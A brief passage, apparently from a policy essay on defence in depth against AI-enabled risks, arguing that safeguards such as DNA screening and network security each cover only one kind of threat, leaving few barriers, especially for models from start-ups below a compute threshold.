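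But only some of the barriers in that set would work against any given danger. DNA screening wouldn't help against an attack on a hospital's network, nor would a secure network help stop a pathogen. There would be only two barriers against either danger, and only one if the model came from a start-up below the compute threshold.
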